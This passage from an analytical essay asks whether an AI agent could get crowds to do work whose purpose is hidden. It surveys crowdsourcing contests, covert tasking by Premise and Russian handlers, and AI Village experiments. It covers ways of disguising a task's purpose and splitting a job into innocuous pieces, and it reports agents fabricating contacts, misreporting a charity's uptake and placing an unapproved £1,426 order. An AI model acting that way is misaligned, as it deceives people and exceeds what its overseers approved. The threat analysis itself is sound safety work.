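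The winning team, which included Cebrian, found three of the five suspects, although none of its members were in the target cities. It offered $500 for a photograph, $100 to the person who had recruited the photographer and $1 for each of the first 2,000 recruits. No team found the other two suspects, who were in London and Stockholm. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* that some of the winning team's members worked only an hour from London.

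The team found suspects through a few well-placed people. Fewer than 50 people "liked" its Facebook page, and it received only one photograph of a suspect from each of the three cities. David Alan Grier, who made a podcast about crowdsourcing, spotted the Washington suspect in a Starbucks at 7:20 p.m., according to Popular Science's *How To Track Down International Jewel Thieves Via Facebook*. A computer science graduate with an interest in crowdsourcing found the Bratislava suspect.

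The wider network still helped, because people passed the message toward the right places. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, compared tweets about the contest with a model in which messages spread between cities without aim. In the model, 5% of messages went to the five target cities, but near the deadline the real share was about 46%. They estimate that people aimed at least about three in ten messages at someone closer to a target. A crowd can therefore do some of an organizer's recruiting, if members know what sort of person the task needs.

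Faking a crowd worked less well. One rival's Twitter following jumped overnight from 37 to more than 12,000, apparently because the team had bought followers, but few other people followed the account afterward. Rahwan and colleagues think participants wanted a team they could trust to win and pay them. Fake accounts might make a riddle look popular without persuading anyone to work on it.

Both of these contests lasted a day, but DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011 took weeks. The agency shredded five handwritten documents, the last into more than 6,000 pieces, posted pictures of the pieces, and offered $50,000 for reassembling the pages. Cebrian joined a team at the University of California San Diego that let anyone log in and move pieces around a shared virtual table. The team promised users a dollar for each correct match if it won, with smaller rewards for recruiters.

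The team started two weeks late, but it attracted more than 3,600 users, solved the first three puzzles in four days and rose to second place. Its users made many mistakes and corrected most of them within minutes. At most a tenth of the users made half of the progress.

Then someone began taking the fourth puzzle apart. In the first attack, one user made 416 moves in under an hour and destroyed most of what 342 users had done with 39,299 moves over 38 hours. The team recovered the lost work by restoring saved versions twice. It also blocked accounts and limited how fast people could move pieces. Users still lost enthusiasm. No new productive player joined after the attacks, and the remaining users took almost ten times as long to recover from setbacks. The team never finished the fourth puzzle and came sixth. The winners used software to match the pieces and had people check the results.

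Years after the contest, the data scientist Nicolas Stefanovitch traced almost all the damage to two people. One was an engineer, identified only as Adam in *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*, who was competing with a friend and thought crowdsourcing was "basically cheating". Adam also claimed to have recruited an army of attackers on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for mass pranks. Stefanovitch found a surge of new users at about the right time, but they did almost no damage. He guesses they got bored because they had nothing to gain. If so, this is a rare record of someone asking an online community to cause trouble and getting little response.

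*Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) uses game theory to analyze this kind of sabotage and finds that the temptation to attack is strongest where an attack does the most damage. Jigsaws are especially vulnerable because scattering pieces is much easier than joining them. The analysis concerns contests, where a rival gains from another team's failure. The sundial agent's riddle has no rivals, but members who discovered that an organizer had deceived them might still have reason to sabotage the work.

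### When nobody holds the answer

A reassembled page either makes sense or doesn't, and DARPA could confirm the location of a balloon. Many investigations have no such test.

Since June 2017, the European Union's police agency, Europol, has asked the public to identify objects in the background of images of child sexual abuse. Its "Trace an Object" page shows only the object, such as a bag or a piece of clothing, and anyone who recognizes it can send an anonymous tip. Knowing where people buy the object may help investigators work out which country to look in.

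By October 2018, the appeals had brought in more than 22,000 tips and led to one arrest, DutchNews.nl (2018) reported. The latest total is 31 victims identified through tips, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* (2026). Work by expert taskforces between 2014 and 2026 led national authorities to identify 1,190 victims. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the experts work with whole images from a huge database while the public sees a few cropped objects. Each of the 31 identifications matters enormously, but an organizer with a deadline could not count on similar results.

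Europol can cope with thousands of useless tips because the tips go privately to investigators, who can check them before anyone acts. It also asks the public to identify objects rather than people, so most wrong answers only waste time.

Neither of these protections was in place after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013. The FBI asked the public for photographs and video, which witnesses were well placed to provide. But members of Reddit, a website of user-run forums, started a forum to find the bombers. They searched pictures of the crowd for people with suspicious bags and singled out several innocent spectators.

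On April 18 the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Some users thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Overnight a false claim spread on Reddit and Twitter that the police had named Tripathi over their radio. By morning the police had identified the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Meanwhile, Tripathi's family, who were still searching for him, had received a stream of abusive messages. Searchers found his body in a river in Providence several days later. His death was unrelated to the bombing. Reddit apologized to the family.

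The Reddit users had plenty of photographs and were willing to spend hours on them, but they lacked a way to tell a correct accusation from a wrong one. They also made their guesses in public, where others could repeat them as facts.

Online communities have done better with mysteries where a wrong guess hurts nobody. In the 1980s a German teenager taped a song from the radio without learning its name, and in 2007 his sister posted a clip online to ask what it was. Interest grew sharply in 2019, and thousands of people eventually joined the search for what they called "the most mysterious song on the internet". They wrote to broadcasters and musicians, and checked one DJ's old playlists.

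In November 2024 a searcher reading old newspaper reports came across a little-known German band called FEX and contacted its members. The song was theirs, and its title was "Subways of Your Mind". Finding the answer had taken 17 years from the first post, and a large community had been searching for more than five of those years. Checking the answer was easy because the musicians recognized their own song and still had a recording.

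### Five people who agree

An organizer who can't check an answer directly might ask several people and accept the majority's answer. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently gets it right 80% of the time. All five are right about 33% of the time, exactly four are right 41% of the time, and exactly three are right 20% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

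The calculation assumes that the five people judge independently. If one person hears a rumor and the other four repeat it, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, though the organizer may feel more confident because everyone agrees. Asking more people also makes the majority less accurate when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, a majority is right about 32% of the time.

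In Boston, thousands of people repeated a claim that none of them had checked, which shows why the MIT team was right to distrust identical reports. Fewer than one report in five was accurate, so counting reports would not have been enough, but differences in wording suggested that several people had actually seen the same balloon.

An AI that relied on a puzzle community would have trouble getting independent answers from its members. Much of the pleasure comes from pooling theories, as the players of *I Love Bees* did, and people who have read one another's theories no longer judge independently. The sundial agent can avoid this problem because it needs photographs rather than opinions, and it can compare the lettering in each picture with the library's records. Confirming that a dial has disappeared would be harder, since a picture of an empty plinth could come from anywhere.

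Crowds do best when any one of many people might happen to see or recognize the answer, and when their submissions are easy to check. Even then, they may take years if few people know the answer. They do badly at deciding who is guilty, and at long jobs in which each step depends on earlier ones and a single hostile participant can undo the work. Most plans for a catastrophe would be more like reassembling the shredded documents than finding the balloons. An AI could limit the damage from a hostile participant by keeping copies and letting each person work only on a separate piece, but it would then have to assemble and check the pieces itself.

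## Have people done useful or harmful work without knowing its purpose?

People have done useful work while trying to do something else, such as score points or sign up for an email account, whereas everyone who searched for DARPA's balloons knew what they were looking for. A few people have helped to hurt someone and said afterward that they had thought it was a game.

### Labels from a guessing game

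In 2003, computers were bad at recognizing what was in a picture, and paying people to describe every image on the web would have cost too much. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish asked what would happen if people labeled images "without realizing they were doing so". They created the ESP Game for this purpose, and anyone could play it in a web browser.

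The game paired two strangers at random, showed them the same picture and gave them no way to communicate. Each player tried to guess what the other was typing. When both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes to get through fifteen pictures. Players had no instructions to describe the picture, but it was all they had in common, so describing it was the easiest way to match. If one typed "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other typed "handbag" and "purse", the picture got the label "purse".

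Von Ahn and Dabbish didn't need to know what was in the picture, because two people who can't talk to each other are unlikely to choose the same wrong word. Once a pair had agreed on a word, the game banned it for that picture, which pushed later pairs toward more specific words. A large group could still have cheated by agreeing to type "a" every time. The designers planned to watch for pairs suddenly agreeing faster and, if that happened, to match players with recordings of earlier games played honestly.

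In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced almost 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 images. Fifteen people who had never played reviewed a sample of the labels. They judged that about 85% would help to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that fewer than 2% were unrelated to it. More than 80% of players came back on another day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each. If they labeled at the average speed, those 33 people did about an eighth of all the work, so the game, like *The Beast*, depended on a few enthusiasts.

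The players wanted points, though, and good labels were only a side effect. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the easiest words to match are the obvious ones, which software could often have predicted from the labels a picture already had. For example, adding "blue" to a picture already labeled "sky" and "clouds" gains little. Google licensed the game in 2006 to improve its image search and closed its version in 2011, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013).

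Von Ahn and Dabbish expected other people to find new uses for the method. One use they suggested was a game in which players would watch security cameras and raise the alarm when they saw something illegal.

### A known word and an unknown one

Von Ahn's next system relied on an obligation instead of a game. A CAPTCHA is a test, often a row of distorted letters, that a website sets to keep out automated programs. People were solving more than 100 million of these a day, and the effort produced nothing except access to the website. Meanwhile, libraries and companies were scanning old books whose faded print defeated text-recognition software about one word in five. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), describe how they set people to work on the unreadable words:

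1. Two programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word isn't in the dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious.
2. The system shows the suspicious word to a web user next to a control word whose answer it already knows. It distorts both and puts them in random order.
3. If the user types the control word correctly, the system assumes that the user is human and records the other answer as a vote.
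4. Each person's answer counts as one vote and each program's as half a vote. An answer needs at least 2.5 votes to win.

Two people can therefore settle a word if they agree with each other and with one of the programs. If both programs are wrong, three people must agree. About two-thirds of the words needed only two people.

After a year, users of more than 40,000 websites had deciphered over 440 million words through reCAPTCHA. The system marked about a quarter of the words in each book as suspicious, so this was enough to complete about 17,600 books. On a sample of old *New York Times* articles, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary software. Professional transcribers made almost as many mistakes on the same articles.

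This is an easy way to check work when nobody has the answers. A worker who gets the known item right is probably reliable, and if several workers give the same answer for the unknown item, that answer is probably correct. The sundial agent could similarly ask about a few dials it already has good photographs of, and give more weight to people who describe those correctly.

Most reCAPTCHA users probably never wondered where the words came from, but Carnegie Mellon University, where von Ahn worked, publicly described the purpose when the service began. Websites that switched to reCAPTCHA usually got fewer complaints from users, which von Ahn and colleagues attribute partly to people who were glad to help digitize books.

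Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later also used it to read house numbers in its street photographs. In 2015 a Massachusetts woman, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, sued Google, alleging that it had gotten free labor from her without telling her. A federal judge dismissed the suit the following year, partly because typing a second word takes only a few seconds. Few people would look hard for a hidden purpose in such a quick task.

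### Players who could find out

The ESP Game helped inspire Foldit, a game that scientists at the University of Washington released in 2008. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Foldit players pull and twist a model of the chain on their screens. Their score rises as the shape's calculated energy falls, because natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. The scientists told players what the work was for and credited more than 57,000 of them in a 2010 paper in *Nature*. In that paper, they compared the players with Rosetta, the laboratory's own software, on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players did better on five and about as well on three.

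In 2011, players of the game Foldit modeled an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had been trying to work out its structure for more than a decade, and the players produced a good enough model within three weeks. The researchers couldn't judge the model's accuracy from its game score, but they knew it was good because it fitted X-ray measurements they already had.

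The score caused more trouble when Foldit asked players to design new proteins. Players found shapes that scored well but looked implausible to a biologist, so the scientists kept changing the rules to close the loopholes. They made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory and reported in 2019 that 56 had folded into stable structures. This was impressive for amateurs, but most of the designs had failed a test that could only be done in a laboratory.

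Borderlands Science reached far more people by putting its puzzles in a game they already played. In April 2020 the makers of *Borderlands 3*, a popular shooting game, added an arcade machine to the game's world. Each puzzle shows columns of colored tiles, and players insert gaps to make the colors line up in rows. The tiles stand for the four letters of the genetic code, and each puzzle is a small part of a comparison of a million genetic sequences from microbes in the human body. Players earn rewards for use in the main game.

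By 2024, more than four million people had solved over 135 million of these puzzles. The project's scientists reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that the results produced a better family tree of the microbes than leading software did. Jérôme Waldispühl, who led the work at McGill University, also helped make *Phylo*, an earlier game for people who wanted to help with genetics. He said *Borderlands* players produced five times as much data in half a day as *Phylo* had in ten years.

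The scientists designed the tile game to be fun first and then fitted the genetics to it. Players could read about the science if they were curious, or ignore it and play for the rewards. Telling the truth didn't keep players away from either project, so an organizer whose purpose is acceptable may gain very little by hiding it.

### Which jobs can become games

All of these jobs could be divided into pieces that people could do separately and understand without seeing the whole. A *Borderlands* player, for example, can line up tiles without knowing what a microbe is. Players chased points even when the score didn't track how useful the work was, as with the ESP Game's obvious labels. When the score did track usefulness, chasing points improved the work.

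Checking sundials fits this pattern well. Each dial is a separate errand, a photograph is useful if the motto is legible, and nobody needs a list of all fourteen to visit one. Writing the guidebook would be much harder to turn into a game, because each chapter depends on the others and paragraphs can't be scored quickly. Foldit is close to the limit of what can be made into a game, since every part of a protein affects the rest. It works because one player can see the whole protein and a computer can score each change immediately.

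A job's purpose is easy to hide when each piece of the job makes sense on its own. The ESP Game's players would have typed the same words whether the labels were going to help blind people use the web or help a government censor it. Splitting a job into small pieces is useful for organizing work even when nobody has anything to hide, so it is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

Software can now label pictures, read old print and predict the shapes of many proteins, so an AI agent would rarely need a crowd for these tasks. It would more likely need someone with a camera in a particular place. Two companies have collected pictures this way on a very large scale.

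### Statues, fountains and drones

From 2021, *Pokémon Go* gave players in-game rewards for scanning real places with their phones. Players had to opt in and upload each recording, according to Taylor's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (*The Guardian*, 2026). Niantic, the developer, sold its games business in 2025. A spin-off called Niantic Spatial now owns nearly 30 billion scans, according to *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S* (NL Times, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

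In December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a company whose customers include militaries. The companies planned a system that would let drones, vehicles and people on the ground use their cameras to work out where they are when GPS is jammed or unavailable. When *Trouw* connected this to the game in June 2026, many players were upset. Floris De Hingh, who had played since the launch, called it "tragic".

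Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its agreement with Vantor does not include sharing the scans and that its AI models are not copies of them. It also said that scans were "one component" in training those models. The company could therefore keep the scans to itself and still supply a model trained on them. It is unclear whether the system the two companies are planning will use such a model. Vantor denied using the players' data directly, but NL Times reported that it would not confirm whether the scans had trained the model it plans to deploy. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, told *Trouw* that the players had contributed "indirectly, perhaps minimally", and that it is hard to trace which parts of a model came from which data.

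The link to drones is also less direct than the headlines suggest. In the announced design, aircraft find their position using Vantor's own three-dimensional maps, while Niantic Spatial's model locates cameras on the ground. Both companies told Taylor that the partnership was at an early stage. But Niantic Spatial wants military customers, and offers them a "decisive mission advantage" in *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations*.

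The players knew they were filming a landmark and sending the footage to a company, and they had accepted its terms. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Taylor that most people don't read such terms before playing a video game. Reading them might not have helped much, since no published reporting shows that Niantic had this partnership in mind in 2021. An AI agent could likewise collect photographs for a harmless reason and later find another use for them.

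### "Safeguard true intent"

Premise, a San Francisco company, runs an app that pays people small sums to answer surveys, photograph buildings or note the price of food. In 2021 Byron Tau of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Premise also worked for the US military. Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* reproduces much of Tau's article. The app did not tell contributors which customer had ordered a task. By 2019 Premise was advertising 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, and it had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017.

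In a 2019 pitch to American special forces in Afghanistan, Premise proposed using its workers to map mosques, banks and internet cafes, and to covertly monitor phone and Wi-Fi signals. It wrote that tasks should "safeguard true intent". Another company document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, that would get people to move around while their phones gathered data in the background. Workers on such a task would misunderstand its purpose as well as who it was for, because the customer would want the phone data and might have no use for the count.

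Premise told the *Journal* that it had discussed such operations only hypothetically, according to Gizmodo. In a public reply, Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". It said it tells contributors that it will own and sell what they collect. It added that market researchers rarely name their clients because doing so could bias the answers. Premise also stated in its privacy policy that some clients might be governments. The objection has some merit, because these workers knew far more than the average user of a free app. But someone photographing a bank in Kabul still couldn't tell whether Premise's client was a competing bank or the US Army.

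Some workers refused tasks they thought were suspicious or unsafe. One man in Afghanistan told the *Journal* that tasks on the app had involved photographing Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked several times. He thought this might be spying and didn't do them, although each task paid about 25 cents and he could usually get five a day. Premise says that contributors in Yemen avoided assessing damaged buildings for a United Nations agency because they thought the area was unsafe, and the company withdrew the task. That task had a good purpose, so people can be put off by a task that looks dangerous whatever it is for.

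In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, screenshots spread on social media showing the Premise app offering money, in Russian, for photographs of Ukrainian sites. A Ukrainian military leader claimed that Russia was using the app to find targets. NBC Bay Area reported that Premise called this "unequivocally false" and suspended its work in the country. Days later, the company announced that a law enforcement body had investigated and cleared it of helping Russia. But IAPP's *Data collection through mobile app raises safety concerns* (2022) notes that workers in Ukraine had been taking photographs for a research project funded by the US Department of Defense.

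Maury Blackman, the company's chief executive, later told a court that publicity about its military and intelligence work could endanger people "simply by virtue of having the Premise app on their phones". Poulson, who published the statement, took it as confirming that work. The statement also implies that someone who had only reported the price of coffee could face a risk they had never agreed to.

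### The "quest" in Kharkiv

In 2024 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had uncovered two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds who were photographing and filming the air defenses around Kharkiv. Russia used the pictures for airstrikes. According to the SBU, a handler from the FSB, Russia's security agency, ran the operation as a "quest" and sent the teenagers coordinates to visit. Neither group knew the other existed. Hon writes in *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?* that the handler also asked them to set fire to military vehicles and railway electrical equipment.

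Hon questions whether the teenagers believed that this was a game. Kharkiv is close to the Russian border and had been under attack since 2022, and Ukraine had made it a crime to reveal the positions of its forces. A fifteen-year-old there would have had a good idea that a photograph of an air defense system would be useful to Russia. The teenagers also had an obvious reason to tell investigators that they had been playing. The SBU is a party to the war and was trying to warn other families, and a story about children tricked by a game makes a memorable warning.

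Still, people can go along with a story without fully believing it. McGonigal found that players of alternate reality games pretend to believe in the story because it makes the game better. A bored teenager might likewise go along with a quest and avoid thinking about who set it. The game wouldn't really deceive the teenager in that case, but it would give them an excuse not to ask who was behind it.

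What participants know can also change along the way. In other Ukrainian cases Hon describes, handlers began with trivial jobs and moved on to serious ones. A 16-year-old in Kharkiv earned €8 for putting up posters that had nothing to do with the war, and he could easily have had no idea what he was getting into. Someone who has moved on to photographing soldiers ought to be suspicious, and anyone who sets fire to a military vehicle in wartime knows that it is a crime. Hon says that most recruits probably suspect the truth before anyone asks them to build a bomb, and that handlers often resort to blackmail and threats when recruits try to leave. Those threats suggest that the game is no longer enough to keep recruits working.

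Money also makes the teenagers' motives harder to judge. Most of the handlers pay, and Hon says only two of 62 people arrested in Poland for suspected sabotage acted mainly out of sympathy for Russia. Payment for a simple errand might make the recruit suspicious, or it might make an odd request look like an ordinary job. In a comment quoted in *Distributed terrorism as ARG*, Hon guesses that Russian recruiters tried many approaches and kept the ones that worked.

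### A prank at the airport

On February 13, 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. Kim, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, died soon afterward. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. Both said the men who hired them had already paid them to play harmless tricks on strangers.

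Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew they were handling poison, citing security footage of them hurrying to the toilets to wash their hands. Other facts fit the women's story better. Four North Korean suspects flew out of the country that day, but both women stayed in Malaysia. Police arrested Doan two days later, when she returned to the same airport, which she probably would have avoided if she had known she was taking part in an assassination.

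No court settled the question. In August 2018, a High Court judge found enough evidence of a planned conspiracy for the murder trial to continue and was not persuaded at that stage by the prank explanation. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason. Doan pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means and went home that May.

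If the women were telling the truth, someone can kill a person at close range while believing it is a joke. The deception would have worked because the act looked silly rather than dangerous, and the women could not have told that the liquid was poison. But the plan depended on accomplices who knew its purpose. According to the prosecution, the North Korean men supplied the poison and directed the women at the airport. The two women were also paid recruits whom the men had trained in person, so the case provides little evidence about whether an anonymous organizer could get the same result from a crowd of volunteers.

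Whether people will do a task without knowing its purpose seems to depend more on what they can see than on the harm it leads to. Hidden purposes are common when people are typing a word, filming a fountain or counting bus stops, because nothing about these tasks looks worrying. They are harder to sustain when the task involves a threatened mosque or an air defense system, and organizers start to lose people or need money and threats to keep them. The public record probably makes purposes look harder to conceal than they are, because it contains only the schemes that someone noticed, and a person who once took a harmless-looking photograph for a bad cause may never find out.

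## Can AI agents organize willing people?

AI agents have openly brought small groups of people together. In the cases below, the people who helped knew, or could easily have found out, that an AI was in charge. An agent that hid its role would need the same skills to attract people, tell them where to go and deal with whatever went wrong.

Much of the evidence comes from the AI Village, an experiment that the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. It puts agents from competing companies in a group chat, gives each one a computer and an email account, and sets them a new goal, usually every week. Staff rarely step in after that, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. But until August 2025 anyone watching online could join the chat, and viewers helped the agents, sent them on random quests and sometimes played tricks on them.

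### A story in Dolores Park

In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, a goal they had chosen themselves. The story, *Resonance*, is interactive science fiction in which the audience votes on what happens next. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people gathered in San Francisco on June 18 to hear it.

The agents struggled to find a venue. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, made up a budget, a phone and a list of contacts, and sent only one email to a venue in 26 days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. They also couldn't make phone calls, so a viewer offered to call a library for them and then pointed out that they could book online. Finally, a staff member told them to stop looking for venues, pick a public park and focus on getting people to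 come.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* recounts how the agents spent four days looking for a mailing list of 93 people that o3 had made up. The other agents had copied it into their memories, and they kept searching after several people told them to stop. Viewers also had to teach the agents to paste links rather than retype them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody was coming, until one of them checked the sign-up form and found eight names.

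Staff found someone to stream the event online. Larissa Schiavo answered a tweet from Sonnet and volunteered to run the event in the park, where she read the story aloud. When a slide was missing its text, Claude Opus 4 rewrote it while the audience waited. Later, as the agents were working out how to order cheese pizza for the attendees, a stranger from a nearby running group walked over and offered them leftover pizza. Nobody had arranged this, and one attendee told the agents that everyone was "pretty spooked". If the agents had billed the event as a mystery, people might well have taken the pizza for a clue, as Berkowitz's players did with the scraps of wood in the basement.

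The agents produced the story, the slides and most of the publicity, but people had to step in for nearly everything else. The event also had an attraction that no later organizer can offer, because AI Digest could call it the first event organized by AI.

### Thirteen promises to clean a park

By February 2026, staff had closed the chat to viewers, so the agents had to find their own helpers. Their goal for the week was to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They searched public complaint records and chose Dolores Park again, along with Devoe Park in the Bronx, where residents had complained about litter 260 times. They then put out formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody replied.

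People did turn up by other routes. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that one San Francisco volunteer signed up after noticing an article the agents had written about why parks stay dirty. A woman named Alice found the project online, offered to publicize it on Tumblr, and later promised to bring a group of four. She knew an AI was behind it, and that was part of the appeal for her, as she wrote that it felt like "what I've always wanted AI to be".

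Two days before the cleanup, an agent noticed that all the documents for Devoe Park gave the wrong address, which would have sent volunteers to another park three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files. Spam filters caught many of their confirmation emails, and a calendar file had the wrong date. San Francisco's parks department wanted three or four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the cleanup there. By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for the Bronx and three for San Francisco. AI Digest's summary gives no turnout figure for the Bronx on Saturday, so it is unclear whether any of those ten came. An AI model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

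The first park anyone cleaned was in Philadelphia. Alice went there on her own initiative that Thursday and sent the agents before-and-after photographs. This was a success for agents whose goal was a clean park, but the sundial agent couldn't have used a picture of a dial in another city.

AI Digest concludes that people engage more when they choose to take part than when an AI formally asks them to. That fits the idea that a riddle might work better than a request. But a single week is weak evidence, and there would have been little to report without Alice.

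### The Manchester meetup

On April 1, 2026, an AI agent named Gaskell hosted a meetup at a hotel in Manchester, England. The meetup was about OpenClaw, the software for running AI agents that Gaskell ran on. The event page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), advertised free entry, five human speakers, three sponsors and a session in which guests could ask Gaskell questions. According to the page, Gaskell had organized the meetup "entirely".

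That was an exaggeration. Semafor reported before the event that Gaskell was one of seven agents and that three people were overseeing them. Gaskell had emailed a Semafor reporter an "exclusive" that it had also offered to other journalists. When the reporter asked which journalists, Gaskell refused to name them, saying its media list was confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell provided them, including the journalists' names. Another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

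Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, said the agents didn't distinguish between public and private conversation. An agent like that would be bad at organizing people secretly, since a curious participant could get its records by asking. The catering order is worrying, though, because the agent had committed people to a large bill before anyone stopped it.

The meetup also relied less on novelty than *Resonance* did. The speakers worked in technology and got an audience for their products and ideas, and one of them worked for a sponsor. The guests could meet useful people. Both groups would have had good reasons to come even if a person had organized everything. An AI doesn't have to be interesting itself if it finds a community that already has reasons to meet.

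### Better agents and a smaller audience

In June 2026, AI Digest gave newer agents the very similar task of organizing an event in San Francisco. It assigned Schiavo, by then an experienced event organizer, to assist them. They needed only five days, compared with 33 for *Resonance*. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), on the first day the agents decided to showcase their work, chose one of two venues Schiavo suggested, and got a sign-up page running. Schiavo signed the rental agreement and later did the shopping and printing.

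The agents also caught mistakes that would probably have been missed a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the address was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the error reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 reviewed all the materials as "Sam", an imaginary shy guest who would never ask for help. It found a sign with outdated times and an activity that would have left Sam stuck, and the agents fixed both the same day. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 just before the event because of a US export control order, and the other agents carried on without it.

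AI Digest's newsletter helped bring in more than 70 sign-ups, but only 15 people came, eight fewer than had come to hear *Resonance*.

The agents still struggled once they had a live audience. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was summarizing its own memory, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it, one as a utility knife, one as a piece of cloth or a strap, and one as a blank white rectangle. An agent checking a crowd's photographs without help may also misread them, although a sharp picture of a sundial is easier to read than a live video feed.

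The agents' charity appeals followed a similar pattern. They raised $1,984 in 2025, but more capable agents raised only $510 in 2026, even though they made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest, because viewers could no longer chat with the agents and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also promoted the appeal mostly to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

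AI Digest had changed the rules as well as the models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the models. The agents now need staff approval to contact anyone who hasn't contacted them first, and staff approve only messages that offer the recipient substantial value. Binksmith says AI Digest introduced this rule because agents often overestimated how much people would gain from hearing from them, or didn't consider it at all. An agent without this rule could reach far more people.

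More messages might not have helped much, though. In October 2025 the agents emailed more than 50 charities about a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. AI Digest counts no responses, but Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, mentions one polite rejection, probably automated, from the charity Heifer International. The agents recorded this rejection as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

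A month earlier, the agents had tried to run a psychology experiment. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had left out the experimental conditions they wanted to compare, so those 39 people had given their time for nothing. An organizer can therefore get enough people to take part, which is the third of the five conditions, and still fail the fourth because it has asked them for the wrong thing.

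Newer models have probably overcome many of the failures of 2025. They are less likely to spend days on an imaginary mailing list or send broken links, and the agents at the 2026 showcase could speak aloud. Some of the help that people gave, such as a room or a printing service, is also easy to buy. Whether strangers open an email, sign up and attend depends much more on the strangers themselves. AI Digest reports that in July 2026, when 22 agents pursued separate goals, Fable 5 sold its first piece of merchandise within ninety minutes, but spam filters quarantined emails to animal welfare researchers. No agent seems to have organized a much larger gathering in the months since.

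### Could an AI run the game itself?

The AI Village agents once came up with something close to the sundial riddle. Staff offered them a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt. The other agents called one another's ideas brilliant and kept adding to the plan, and within five minutes it included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a launch that followed the sun through 24 time zones. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the AI Village, writes that the project, the Global Data Mosaic, "collapsed under its own weight". In August 2025 the agents also worked on a simpler project with the same name, which asked people for photographs, but they lost two days because nobody else could open their form.

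Kozobarich doubts that more capable models alone would prevent this kind of failure. Each addition was sensible on its own, and the failure happened because the agents never told one another to stop. A single agent with a list of fourteen sundials might do better.

In 2023, Niccolo Pescetelli of the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) and Manuel Cebrian, from MIT's balloon team, tested whether a language model could design and run an alternate reality game. The test was one of a series of Halloween experiments. In the 2018 experiment, Pescetelli let random internet users control his movements as he tried to solve puzzles.

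NJIT reports that they ran seven tests and asked the model to build a game around real situations, such as being stranded in a parking lot in a large city. The model wrote coherent stories and puzzles and adapted them to the player's actions and to pictures of the surroundings. But it tended to lose track of the original story as new messages came in. It also sometimes gave too much weight to the instruction "this is not a game", the slogan of *The Beast*, and made the experience more intense without enough regard for the player's consent. In a horror game inspired by *The Blair Witch Project*, it tried to frighten the player and took little account of their comfort.

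Players of *The Beast* knew that the slogan was part of the game. A model that doesn't recognize this convention might treat a player's distress as a sign that the game is going well. Pescetelli and Cebrian called for human oversight and for studies with players, since their own tests mainly showed what the model could write.

A more recent experiment did use players. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) had nine experienced players try an automated game master built for short adventures in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons*. One language model tells the story and controls the enemies, and another checks whether each action a player attempts fits the rules and the plot. To save space, the storytelling model receives a summary of the plot, notes about what has happened nearby, and only the last three phases of play.

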